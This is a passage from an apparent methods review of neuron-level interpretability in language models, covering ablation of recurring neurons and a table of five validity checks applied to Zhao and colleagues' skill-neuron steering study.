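Li and Subramani (2026) apply two of these checks to groups of neurons in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the 10% of feed-forward neurons with the largest estimated effects, then kept those that recurred in at least half of the examples. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size, and the additional loss was about 51% of the model's original accuracy. The recurring neurons also mattered more for their own task than for others.

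The recurring neurons made up only about 4% of those selected for a typical example. Each model has at least 229,376 neurons, so the top 10% is about 23,000 or more per example, and most of those probably have small effects that vary with the wording. The recurring neurons are better candidates for representing something about the task. The selection also depends on how the effects are estimated. For the same task, two estimation methods produced sets that shared only 16% of their combined neurons.

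The table applies five such tests to the work of Zhao and colleagues:

| Test | What it guards against | Did Zhao and colleagues run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Steer random neurons from the same layer, at matched doses | Any push of that size having the effect | Partly. They swept random neurons to measure linearity, but compared their top-ranked neurons only with those of other ranking methods |
| Stay within the neuron's normal activations | Effects that the model never produces itself | Partly. A range of ±10 covers most activations, but not each neuron's own range |
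| Use other prompts and other answer tokens | A link to one wording or one word | Yes. Skill neurons carried over to new instructions and examples, but much less to new answer tokens |
| Remove the neuron as well as enhancing it | Influence that the model doesn't rely on | No. They shifted the chosen neurons only in the direction that helps the answer |
| Compare the effect with the texts that activate the neuron | An effect without the matching information | No. They compared the accuracy of slope and activation probes, but not what activates individual neurons |

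The drop with new answer tokens limits the third test's support for the broader claim. The probes also provide something close to a random comparison, and even the lowest-ranked groups succeed, so it is hard to say that the top-ranked neurons are special.

The missing tests would take little extra computation. NeurGrad already needs the sign of every neuron's activation, so the activations are available on every prompt. Multiplying each activation by its gradient estimates how removing the neuron would change the output, and sorting the prompts by activation shows what activates the neuron. A few thousand removals would be enough to check the estimates for the neurons with the steepest slopes.
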